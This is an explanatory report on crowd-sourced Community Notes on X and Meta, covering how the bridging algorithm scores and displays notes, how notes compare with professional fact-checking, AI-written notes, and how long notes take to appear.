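# Crowd notes ranked by cross-viewpoint agreement: their speed against AI-generated misinformation, and what changes when AI writes the notes

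## Crowd notes and professional fact-checking: how each works

A crowd note is a short, sourced correction or piece of context that a user, or a user's software, writes for someone else's social media post. Other volunteers rate the note, and the platform attaches it to the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Twitter started the first large programme of this kind, Birdwatch, in 2021, and it now runs on X as Community Notes. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since announced their own versions. In professional fact-checking, the older method, journalists investigate a claim and publish a verdict under editorial standards, and a platform may then act on the verdict.

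Generative AI affects both the posts and the notes that correct them. It makes convincing false pictures, videos and articles cheap to produce in quantity, and it can also research and draft notes. In June 2026, a single automated writer built by X's own staff produced 52% of the notes that X displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

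### From post to note on X

*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines several posts, including an Instagram video with false claims about Vaxelis, a six-in-one vaccine for children. The US bureau of the news agency AFP had published an article debunking the video. Suppose someone posts the same video on X.

A viewer who doubts the video can request a note. Once enough people have asked, X shows an alert under the post to its "top writers", as *Request a Note* (2025) describes. According to Miller and colleagues, top writers are contributors (people enrolled to write or rate notes) who have at least ten more approved notes than rejected ones over their lifetime and a hit rate of at least 4%. The hit rate is approved notes minus rejected notes, divided by all of the writer's counted notes. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified,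 so requests reach few people, and most go unanswered. Of the 98,685 requested posts that *Request a Note* covers, 12% received a note from a top writer prompted by the requests. Requests also cluster on posts with many views and influential authors, according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), although displaying them does make top writers act sooner. A vaccine video that circulates among a few thousand parents may never collect enough requests to trigger an alert.

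Contributors can write a note on any post without waiting for a request. To enrol, a person must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept a clean record. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and may write their own only once their rating score reaches 5. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that this score rises when a person's ratings match a note's eventual verdict and falls when they do not. Newcomers therefore earn the right to write by predicting which notes raters as a whole will accept.

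A note on X can be up to 280 characters long and must include a link to a source. The writer must also classify the post as misleading or not misleading. For the vaccine video, a writer might link to a health agency or to AFP's article. A contributor who thinks the video needs no correction can write a competing note saying so, and such notes often open with "NNN", for "note not needed".

At this stage only contributors can see the note. They mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as weak sourcing. X then applies a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, instead of counting a majority. It infers who usually disagrees from past ratings alone, and a note must generally score about 0.40 on the part of its approval that raters' viewpoints do not explain. The result is one of three statuses:

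- "Currently Rated Helpful": X displays the note under the post to everyone (a shown note).
- "Currently Rated Not Helpful": raters have turned the note down (a rejected note).
- "Needs More Ratings": there is no verdict, and ordinary users do not see the note (an undecided note).

Mohammadi and colleagues found that between January 2021 and January 2025, 87.7% of notes on X stayed undecided and 8.3% were shown, which leaves about 4% rejected. Counted by post, 13.55% of those with at least one proposed note ever had one on display. Many undecided notes had too few ratings to be shown, whether or not their raters agreed. A note needs roughly ten ratings before it can be shown and five before it can be rejected, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. Other notes failed even though the post drew plenty of attention. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of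 his own mugshot drew 90 notes, the most of any post in the four-year dataset, and none of them was shown to the public.

New ratings can move a shown note back to undecided. X's staff cannot edit a note, and X does not remove or label a post merely because it has a note. The person who posted the vaccine video could ask for an additional review, and the video would stay up throughout.

Meta's Community Notes, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses the same process with different settings. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, notes can run to 500 characters, raters choose only between helpful and not helpful, and a contributor's ratings start to count after the tenth. A published note can disappear and reappear for two weeks, and then its status locks. Meta also notifies some people who had already commented on or shared the post, which helps reach those who saw the claim before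 the correction. If raters agree, Meta copies the note to identical or nearly identical posts.

### The same claim at a fact-checker's desk

A professional fact-checker first decides whether to check the vaccine video. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries in May 2024. These projects can examine only a small fraction of what people post, and they favour claims that are spreading fast or could do serious harm. If a platform pays per fact-check, that can distort the choice by giving organisations a reason to pick easy claims.

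Next, the journalist investigates the claim. If it is about vaccine safety, for example, they may have to find the underlying study and ask specialists what it shows. This step is the hardest for volunteers to copy, because the information that settles a claim is often not online and someone has to get it from an expert or a witness. Editors then cross-check the draft, and the organisation publishes an article with its reasoning and usually a verdict.

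A published fact-check changes nothing on the platform where the video is circulating unless the platform has an arrangement with the fact-checker. Meta's arrangement was the most developed. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes how the arrangement works in the countries where it still operates. A partner organisation rates a post "false", "altered" or "partly false". Meta puts a notice on the post, tells the person who posted it, and may show it to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse it as an advertisement. The person who posted it can appeal. A platform can also extend the label to matching copies.

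A note on one of Meta's platforms carries none of those penalties. It adds information without reducing the post's reach, so any effect has to come through readers who see the note. The fact-checking programme combined a label with a cut in distribution, and a fair comparison has to separate the effects of the two.

The two systems also accept different material. Meta's fact-checkers may not rate opinion or politicians' speech, but contributors may write notes on both. The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the country's first national vote since Meta dropped its US fact-checkers. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that election notes covered politicians, whom the old programme exempted, but that some notes added comment or context without checking a factual claim.

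Professional fact-checking and crowd notes differ in what makes a correction legitimate. A fact-checker's verdict rests on evidence and on an editor who answers for it, while a note is displayed when raters agree on it. Augenstein and colleagues object that this treats facts as something to negotiate, since raters may fail to agree on a plainly correct note when the claim is politically charged. Supporters reply that a correction nobody trusts does little good, and that agreement across camps is a decent sign of trust. Both points can be true, and in practice the two systems overlap. About one note in twenty on X explicitly refers to a fact-checking source, according to a 2025 analysis that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, so a platform that stops paying fact-checkers may also weaken its notes.

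### How the programmes developed

Twitter opened Birdwatch in January 2021 as a pilot for about 1,000 selected users (Dwoskin, 2021, *Twitter’s Birdwatch pilot is an experiment in using crowdsourcing to police misinformation*). Twitter kept the notes separate from its main service. Keith Coleman, the Twitter executive in charge, said they would not affect how people saw tweets (quoted in Reason, 2021).

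Birdwatch at first counted votes without regard to who cast them. In February 2021, Twitter raised the cut-off for a helpful note from 0.5 to 0.84 and the minimum number of ratings from three to five. Poynter (2021) found that 126 of nearly 2,700 notes passed the new test. Contributors still tended to approve notes from their own political side, so Twitter replaced the count with the bridging algorithm. The pilot stayed small until about the time Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Musk embraced the project, which was renamed Community Notes, and from late 2022 all users could see the notes that passed. According to the newsletter Indicator, almost 1.3 million people had enrolled by 2025, and more than 280,000 had written at least one note.

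Other companies followed in 2025. On 7 January Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduce notes built on X's published algorithm. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", but the move was widely seen as an attempt to please President Trump (Free Malaysia Today, *TikTok launches crowd-sourced debunking tool in US*, 2025). TikTok announced Footnotes in April and opened it to American users on 30 July with nearly 80,000 contributors, according to Presser (2025), the company's head of operations. Indicator reviewed 100 proposed footnotes and was sceptical that the feature would succeed (*I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to*). YouTube says it is also testing notes, but its 2025 test was so small that Indicator could not find any.

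*Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed that people and language models should both draft notes, but that only people should rate them. X then admitted its first AI note writer, an account that drafts and submits notes automatically, on 2 September 2025. A year later, X was displaying 86% more new notes a day from human and AI writers combined.

In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and it says it will move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident that notes work. Fact-checkers are worried (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). The Oversight Board took no position in March on whether Meta should keep fact-checkers, but by September it was urging Meta to keep fact-checking alongside notes (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking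 with Community Notes*).

### Which data are public

Nearly all the evidence about crowd notes comes from X, because X lets anyone download the notes, the individual ratings and each note's status history, and run the scoring code on them. X releases status data after 48 hours. It has also released the code of its own AI note writer.

DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) wrote in December 2025 that Meta had released neither its data nor its code. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, but gave the Board only some headline figures, in confidence. In its June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta offered to share "additional details" but named no dataset or date. In September, Meta still wrote on its public page that it was working out how to share such information. Outsiders can therefore read the notes Meta has published, but cannot count the ones that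 failed or see how people voted on them. TikTok and YouTube share no data at scale either.

Findings from X may not apply to Meta's platforms. The Board had to rely on those findings, but warned that Meta's platforms differ from X in size, in their users and in how posts spread.

### What "does it work" can mean

People who argue over whether crowd notes work are often judging them by different measures, and a change that improves one measure can worsen another. For example, a stricter threshold for displaying notes should keep out more bad ones, but it also leaves more false posts uncorrected and delays the notes that do appear.

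Speed here means the time from a post to its correction. On X, the two main parts are the writing delay before the first note exists and the rating delay before that note gets a verdict. These delays need different remedies, because writing notes faster doesn't fix a shortage of raters. Professional fact-checkers spend most of their time investigating and editing.

Coverage is the share of misleading posts that receive a correction, and is easily confused with the number of posts corrected. Meta told Mantzarlis that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its US fact-checking programme. Mantzarlis looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found a corrective note on 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. The vaccine video was among those without one. Both statements may be true if contributors mostly annotate posts that fact-checkers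 would not have chosen. AFP's choices are not a representative sample of all falsehoods, but they lean towards claims that a professional thought worth checking.

The algorithm measures whether raters with different views found a note helpful, but it does not measure accuracy. Notes that raters find helpful can also be accurate. A 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines, which Miller and colleagues cite, judged 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a good result, but it covers one well-documented subject and does not show how many accurate notes stayed hidden.

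Even a correct note has little effect if most people see the post before the note appears, or if those who see the note still believe and share the post.

Resistance to manipulation is the hardest quality to judge from outside. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which posted an unfounded story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it was rated helpful in about three hours. The account then asked its roughly 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note was undecided again. The timing suggests the appeal worked, though ordinary raters could also vote during that time. Fact-checking desks don't hold public votes, so they can't be manipulated this way. Their weak points are funding, staff safety in some countries and, as Meta's January 2025 decision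 showed, platforms' willingness to keep using their verdicts.

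## How the bridging algorithm decides which notes are shown

X's bridging algorithm evaluates each note by its note score, the part of the note's approval that raters' viewpoints do not explain. It estimates this score by fitting a statistical model to all the ratings at once.

### Origins

A large enough group of like-minded people, or an organised campaign, could meet Birdwatch's early 84% test without persuading anyone else. Twitter replaced the test on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). *Birdwatch*, by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter (2022), describes the replacement, which uses matrix factorisation, a technique from recommender systems that estimates from past ratings what each user likes and what each item offers. A recommender uses these estimates to show people the items closest to their taste. Bridging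 instead rewards agreement across positions, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains.

The term "bridging-based ranking" came from outside Twitter. Aviv Ovadya coined it in a white paper while Twitter was developing its method, and cited Birdwatch as an example. The term describes systems that reward content that is well received across divided audiences. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) widened the idea to anything that allocates people's attention, including recommender systems, online tools for collective dialogue and deliberations with a human facilitator. They treat bridging as a property that any of these can have, and they aim to counter destructive division. Birdwatch also aimed to inform people about misleading posts, and a system could bridge very well yet fail to do that.

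Polis, an earlier, related tool for online public consultation, sorts participants into clusters of opinion and promotes the statements that every cluster accepts. Birdwatch instead places each person on a continuous line, so nobody has to decide how many clusters there are or where one ends.

### The model

X first turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Raters seldom use the middle option. It made up 3.0% of the 133 million ratings in the analysis by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. The model then predicts every rating from a handful of quantities:

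> predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note score + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The global average measures how readily raters as a whole approve of notes. Leniency is how much more or less generous one rater is than that average. The note score is the note's appeal after accounting for the formula's other terms.

The product at the end of the formula adjusts the predicted rating for how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. For a note at +1, it adds 0.5 if the rater is at +0.5 and subtracts 0.5 if the rater is at −0.5. For a note at 0, raters' viewpoints don't change the predicted rating.

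The model is not given labels for who is on the left or the right, and this part of the system does not use the text of the note or the post. Raters who keep approving of the same notes end up near each other on the line, and raters who keep disagreeing end up on opposite sides of zero. In the United States, left-leaning raters usually have negative factors and right-leaning raters usually have positive ones.

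To find the numbers, a computer starts from rough guesses, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts everything in small steps to make the following total as small as possible:

> sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global average² + leniency² + note score²) + 0.03 × (rater's factor² + note's factor²)

The first term is ordinary least squares. The other two penalise large values. In the 2022 paper's dataset, the average note had ten ratings and the median note only four, so without the penalties a few ratings would strongly influence the fit. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the same two penalty weights for the version of the code they reran on notes up to mid-2024.

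According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a note must have a score above 0.4 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and +0.5 to be shown. A note that appeals very strongly to one side therefore stays hidden even if its score is above 0.4.

### A worked example

Ignoring the penalties for now, suppose the global average is 0.2 and every rater's leniency is 0. Twenty people rate a note, each at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint line.

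Sixteen raters at +0.5 all find the note helpful, and four raters at −0.5 all find it unhelpful, so 80% approve. The model matches the first group's ratings when 0.2 + note score + 0.5 × note factor = 1, and the second group's when 0.2 + note score − 0.5 × note factor = 0. Solving the two equations gives a note score of 0.3 and a note factor of 1. The note stays hidden, and another hundred approvals from people at +0.5 would not change its score, because the model already predicts their approval.

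If instead there are ten raters on each side and eight on each side approve, overall approval is again 80%, but both groups have the same average, so viewpoint explains none of the variation in ratings. The note's factor is 0, its score is 0.6, and it passes.

| Helpful ratings at +0.5 | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Overall approval | Note score | Note's factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.30 | 1.00 | Hidden |
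| 16 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 85% | 0.43 | 0.75 | Hidden |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Shown |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.00 | Shown |

The note with 85% approval would have passed Birdwatch's old 84% test, and it also clears the 0.4 threshold. Only the limit on its factor keeps it from being shown. With these numbers, if everyone on one side approves, the threshold alone would require just over a fifth of the other side to approve too. The factor limit raises that to more than half. The two sides need not approve at equal rates, as the note with ten approvals on one side and six on the other illustrates.

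The penalties lower both of the scores worked out above, so 0.3 and 0.6 are upper figures.

### What the penalties do

The penalty on the note score is five times as heavy as the penalty on the factors, and much of the bridging comes from that ratio. If all 20 raters sit at +0.5 and all of them approve, the ratings supply only one equation: note score + 0.5 × note factor = 0.8. A score of 0.8 with a factor of 0 fits perfectly, and so does a score of 0.3 with a factor of 1. The ratings are therefore equally consistent with an excellent note and a merely partisan one, because nobody from the other side has rated it.

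The penalties determine how the model divides approval between the note's score and its factor. If both were penalized equally, the exact fit with the lowest penalty would have a score of 0.64 and a factor of 0.32, and X would show the note. The model actually penalizes the score five times as heavily as the factor, so the score is about 0.36, the factor is about 0.89, and the note stays hidden. The model therefore attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible, and the score reflects only the rest. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on the score because they thought that showing a poor note would do more damage, to users and to Twitter's reputation, than failing to show a good one.

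The weights are therefore a policy choice as well as a technical one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the platform determines how much divisive material goes without a note, openly by setting thresholds and less visibly by setting the strength of the penalties.

The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the pull towards zero is the same for every note, while the evidence pulling the other way grows with each rating. If a note's raters are evenly split between the sides, its score shrinks to *n* / (*n* + *k*) of its unpenalised value, where *n* is the number of ratings and *k* is the number of ratings the penalty is equivalent to. With *k* = 3, chosen only to make the effect visible, a note with an unpenalised score of 0.6 would score 0.38 after 5 ratings, 0.52 after 20 and 0.58 after 100. It would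 fail after 5 ratings and pass after 20, even though the proportion of raters who like it has not changed.

Penalizing notes with few ratings is a sensible precaution with small samples, but a good note may never collect enough ratings to escape the penalty if it is on an obscure post or appears after people have stopped looking. A low score can therefore mean that raters disliked the note or that few of them saw it.

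### One line of disagreement

The model uses a single dimension for viewpoint, although people disagree about more than left and right. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the typical error on ratings held back from the fit only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add dimensions as the pool of contributors grew. The pool has since grown enormously, but according to *Two Fault Lines* X still uses one dimension "to avoid overfitting", because extra dimensions might fit quirks in the data that do not carry over to new ratings. X still expects to add more dimensions.

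The simplification has held up fairly well across countries, although Twitter tested the system only on Americans. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the political positions of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed. They checked whether an account's position on its country's main political divide predicted which side of zero the notes on its posts fell on. The predictions averaged 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and almost the same share of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

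In Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions, not just left against right. Where two such divisions matter, a model that gives each person one number has to blend them or ignore one. Left and right could then both support a note that, for example, many people who distrust institutions reject, and the model couldn't record that split separately.

Chuai and colleagues fitted a far richer model, with 200 dimensions for each rater, and it reproduced the observed ratings very closely. They wanted to describe raters, not predict new votes, so they dropped the penalties and measured the fit on the same ratings they had used to build the model. Their result therefore does not show that X would choose notes better with more dimensions.

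X instead runs the one-dimensional model several times on different subsets of the data. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's public guide to the algorithm, describes three kinds of run. The Core model covers notes whose ratings come mostly from countries where the programme is well established, and the Expansion model extends scoring to countries where it is newer. Topic models use only the notes and ratings on a particular subject. X assigns posts to subjects by looking for certain words and then training a classifier on the results, so this step does use text. A topic model can give raters different positions on its subject from the ones they hold in general. A final step reconciles the results into one status for each note.

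### The checks around the model

Before the first fit, X drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten. The first fit produces provisional verdicts, which X uses to decide whose ratings to count.

In the 2022 design, at least 66% of a person's ratings had to match the provisional verdicts. To prevent people from copying the outcome, the test counted only the first five ratings on each note, and only if they came in the note's first 48 hours, before Twitter published any data on how others had voted. Raters who also wrote notes needed at least five shown notes for every rejected one. Community Notes' *contributor scores*, a later page of the guide, has a slightly different version of this rule. After these tests, X fits the model again without the people who failed.

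The filter removed roughly half of all raters and half of all ratings in the 2022 data. It should exclude careless and hostile raters, but it also excludes anyone who often disagrees with the eventual result, including some who are right. The topic models don't use this filter because it would leave them with too few ratings.

X originally rejected notes that scored −0.08 or lower, which left those between −0.08 and 0.40 undecided. In February 2025, X added a second way to reject a note, based directly on the ratings from people on each side of zero. At least three people on each side must have rated the note, neither side's average may exceed 0.4, and the mean of the two averages may not exceed 0.3. This rule needs no fitted note score, but it still relies on the model to determine which side each rater is on.

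Several further checks can stop or delay a note that has passed the threshold:

- **Rating tags.** X runs a version of the model on the tags (the reasons that raters tick) to do with harassment and abuse. It also raises the threshold, or blocks the note entirely, if an unexpected number of people tag the note "incorrect" when their past behaviour suggested that they would not.
- **Explanation tags.** *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a research dataset with an outline of the scoring pipeline, describes a late step in which X looks for two tags that sum up why raters reached their verdict. If it can't find two, the note goes back to undecided.
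- **A stabilisation period.** Every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings arrive. If a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes.
- **Locking.** X fixes a note's status once the note is two weeks old.

The stabilisation period uses a logistic regression model trained on notes that qualified at some point and then either kept or lost their status. In March 2025, Community Notes expanded the model to consider how widely the approving raters are spread along the viewpoint line, whether ratings came in bursts, and how other notes on the same post have fared. For example, if raters keep saying that a post needs no note, a new note on it will probably meet the same response. X sets the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that would have kept their status anyway. The model can only postpone a note, for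 up to 180 minutes, after which the note score determines whether it is shown.

X keeps adjusting these rules. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) reports that in November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate note scores, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. The core formula still accounts for most verdicts. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted it to the public data up to March 2025, their note scores separated shown notes from the rest with an accuracy of 0.92, and rejected notes from the rest with 0.97, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

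Meta started from X's code but has since changed the calculation. In the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta says it measures "helpfulness" and "consensus" separately and combines them into one score. Helpfulness is a count of helpful ratings from people who have rated enough notes to have a usable history. X's formula has no such count, so the thresholds and worked example above apply only to X.

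### Why shown notes disappear

The stabilisation period exists because many notes used to appear briefly and then disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status.

Notes received many more ratings as soon as they became visible, and the new raters were more sharply divided. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while people with opposing records became more negative. In the worked example, a note that began with eight approvals out of ten on each side would drift towards full approval on one side and rejection on the other. Its factor would move away from zero and its score would fall. In the counterfactual analysis, negative ratings from opponents accounted for a substantial part of the disappearances.

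Notes about health and politics, and notes on posts by influential people, were more likely to disappear. The study's data don't show how many of the hostile ratings came from campaigns and how many came from ordinary readers who disliked the note when they first saw it. The data also end before the March 2025 changes, so the share of notes that disappear may be lower now.

### Agreement and truth

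The note score measures agreement that a note is helpful, and the formula uses only people's ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the system as "relying on consensus rather than factuality".

The score also doesn't reflect agreement among the public at large. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings up to December 2025 and found that about 20% of raters gave about 80% of them. The most active raters were also markedly more partisan than the rest and kept returning to notes on the same people's posts. When the team reran X's code without some of these raters, a different set of notes passed. Agreement between two committed minorities may still be useful, but it is different from agreement between typical users.

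The score is also only an estimate of agreement. Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated raters and notes whose real qualities they had set, so they could count its mistakes. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to be shown. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it showed were undeserving. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't error rates for X. But they suggest that sparse data cause many of the failures, since the same algorithm did very well with full data.

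The best argument for treating agreement across political viewpoints as a sign of truth is that partisans on the left and right who misjudge notes tend to err in opposite directions. If both approve of the same note, good evidence is a more likely explanation than party loyalty. Experiments support this up to a point. Chuai and colleagues cite studies in which small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people came close to professional fact-checkers when they rated the accuracy of news. However, participants in such experiments usually judge what the researchers give them, while X's raters choose what to rate.

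Twitter tested whether bridging selected better notes than the old 84% rule. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not part of Birdwatch. Some saw a misleading tweet alone, and others saw the same tweet with a note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, which was no better than the average for all notes in the survey. Notes chosen by matrix factorisation, the bridging method, made them 41% less likely to agree. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

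The 41% is probably too high, because Twitter used this same survey to choose among competing algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison tends to have benefited partly from chance. A second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 tested the chosen algorithm on new notes and found a reduction of 26%. That survey used a lower threshold for including notes than Twitter used for displaying them, which may also have weakened the result. When the researchers asked whether the tweet was "accurate", instead of whether people agreed with its specific claim, they found no significant effect. They suspected that some people accept that a fact is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

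The surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds about tweets that contributors had already judged misleading. None of this tested whether the notes were accurate, so a persuasive but false note on a true tweet would have looked equally successful. Support for the claim that shown notes are usually accurate has to come from studies that check them against evidence, such as the 2024 study of COVID-19 notes.

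Raters with different viewpoints can agree on a note that is false, and they can fail to agree on one that is correct. A correct note can fail because its subject divides people along the same line the model measures, which makes elections a weak spot. It can also fail because it is badly written or sounds combative, or because raters accept it as accurate but think the post was an obvious joke. All of these lead to "not helpful" ratings, which count the same in the score whatever the reason.

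Errors in the other direction are harder to detect. Some false beliefs are common on both sides of politics, and raters on both sides may approve a note that repeats one. Wojcik and colleagues worried from the start about weakly sourced notes that appeal to common assumptions. Bridging offers no protection against such notes when raters with different viewpoints agree on them. The check on unexpected "incorrect" tags may catch some, but only if enough raters recognize the error and tag it.

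## How long notes take to appear, compared with fact-checks

A note that raters on both sides find helpful can still appear after much of a post's sharing has happened. The typical note shown on X appears about 15 hours after the post, while about half of a post's retweets come in its first five hours, according to *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel, 2024). Most of that wait is the time it takes for someone to write the note and for others to rate it. When a claim is new, volunteers usually write a note before professional fact-checkers publish, but nobody seems to have measured whether notes or fact-checks reach the public first.

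### Writing delay and rating delay

*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of the delay into writing and rating time. It covers 6,336 English-language notes on health posts, all of which had reached a verdict by mid-October 2025. For text posts, the median writing delay was 6.3 hours and the median rating delay was 7.3 hours. The medians were 7.1 and 6.6 hours for posts with images, and 6.1 and 6.4 hours for posts with video. Among notes that reached a verdict, contributors were no slower to respond to videos than to written claims.

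An overlapping team had earlier found a longer writing delay. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, studied 25,484 posts with health claims in their text, using notes up to early August 2025:

| Share of cases | First note written within | Verdict reached within a further |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 50% | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 75% | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
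| 90% | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

The two studies agree almost exactly on the rating delay for text posts but differ by four hours on the writing delay. A likely cause is that Fu and colleagues timed only notes that reached a verdict, whereas Wu and colleagues seem to have timed the first note on every post. Late notes often never reach a verdict, so leaving out notes without one removes many of the late ones. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the longer contributors took to write a note, the less likely X was to show it and the longer raters took to approve it. This is probably because few contributors still come across the post by then, so a delay in writing tends to lengthen the rating delay too. Ten more weeks of data can't explain the four-hour difference, because both datasets go back years.

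At the median, writing takes longer than rating. Among the slowest cases, rating takes longer, with one verdict in ten taking more than three days and one first note in ten taking more than two.

Wu and colleagues also give a median of 17.6 hours for the whole wait, which is the sum of their two medians. But the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians of its parts. Suppose three notes have writing delays of 1, 10 and 40 hours and rating delays of 30, 7 and 2 hours, respectively. The median delays, 10 and 7 hours, add up to 17, but the total waits are 31, 17 and 42 hours, so the median wait is 31 hours. The true median for health notes could be higher or lower than 17.6 hours.

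*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* reports a median rating delay of 6.2 hours for notes that X went on to show and 5.0 hours for notes it rejected. The averages were 21.7 and 43.7 hours. X needs fewer ratings to reject a note than to show one, which may be why the typical rejection comes sooner, though some take many days.

Mohammadi and colleagues call the wait between writing a note and displaying it "a central caveat" of the system, and suggest that echo chambers and political polarisation slow agreement. X also deliberately delays notes with the stabilisation period of 30 minutes to three hours.

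Writing delays have fallen considerably since the pilot. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) reports that the delay averaged 5.21 days while notes were still hidden from ordinary users. It fell to 3.08 days after Twitter made notes visible in the United States in October 2022, and to 1.82 days after it made them visible worldwide that December. The programme was also adding contributors during this time, so visibility may not fully explain the drop.

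By 2026, rating notes looks like a larger obstacle than writing them. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers posts on which users asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to check a claim. Of the 4,565 such posts that received any note, 45.5% already had one before the first question to Grok, and the median first note came half an hour after the question. Of the 968 posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% displayed it before the question, and the median was 7.3 hours after. The two groups contain different posts, so the gap between the medians doesn't measure the rating delay. Still, when a user first asked Grok about a post, contributors had often already written a note that the user couldn't see.

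According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), X received 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%. AI note writers can draft a note within minutes, but this shortens only the time it takes to write a note.

### Why published delays range from minutes to months

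Researchers and X have published very different figures for the full wait before a note appears. The longest comes from a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), which Chopra (2025) covered for AFP in *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published*. The shortest comes from X's October 2024 announcement of "lightning notes", described in Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’*. Several academic studies give figures in between, as does *The trust-consensus paradox*, an analysis by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation.

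| Wait for a shown note | Kind of figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | Fastest case | One note, 2024 | Engadget |
| 14.3 hours | Median | December 2022 to 2023 | Renault and colleagues |
| 15.5 hours | Average | The same data | Renault and colleagues |
| 15.3 hours | Median | First shown note on each post | *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* |
| 65.7 hours | Average | The same data | *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* |
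| 15.6 hours | Median | English posts, March 2024 to March 2025 | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| 46 hours | Median or average | About five posts on two hurricanes | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| 14 days | Average | 2025 | Chopra, on DDIA |
| Over 100 days | Average | 2022 | Chopra, on DDIA |

The medians for X as a whole differ by no more than an hour and a half, but the averages differ greatly. Nudo and colleagues cite another average, of more than 24 hours, from earlier work.

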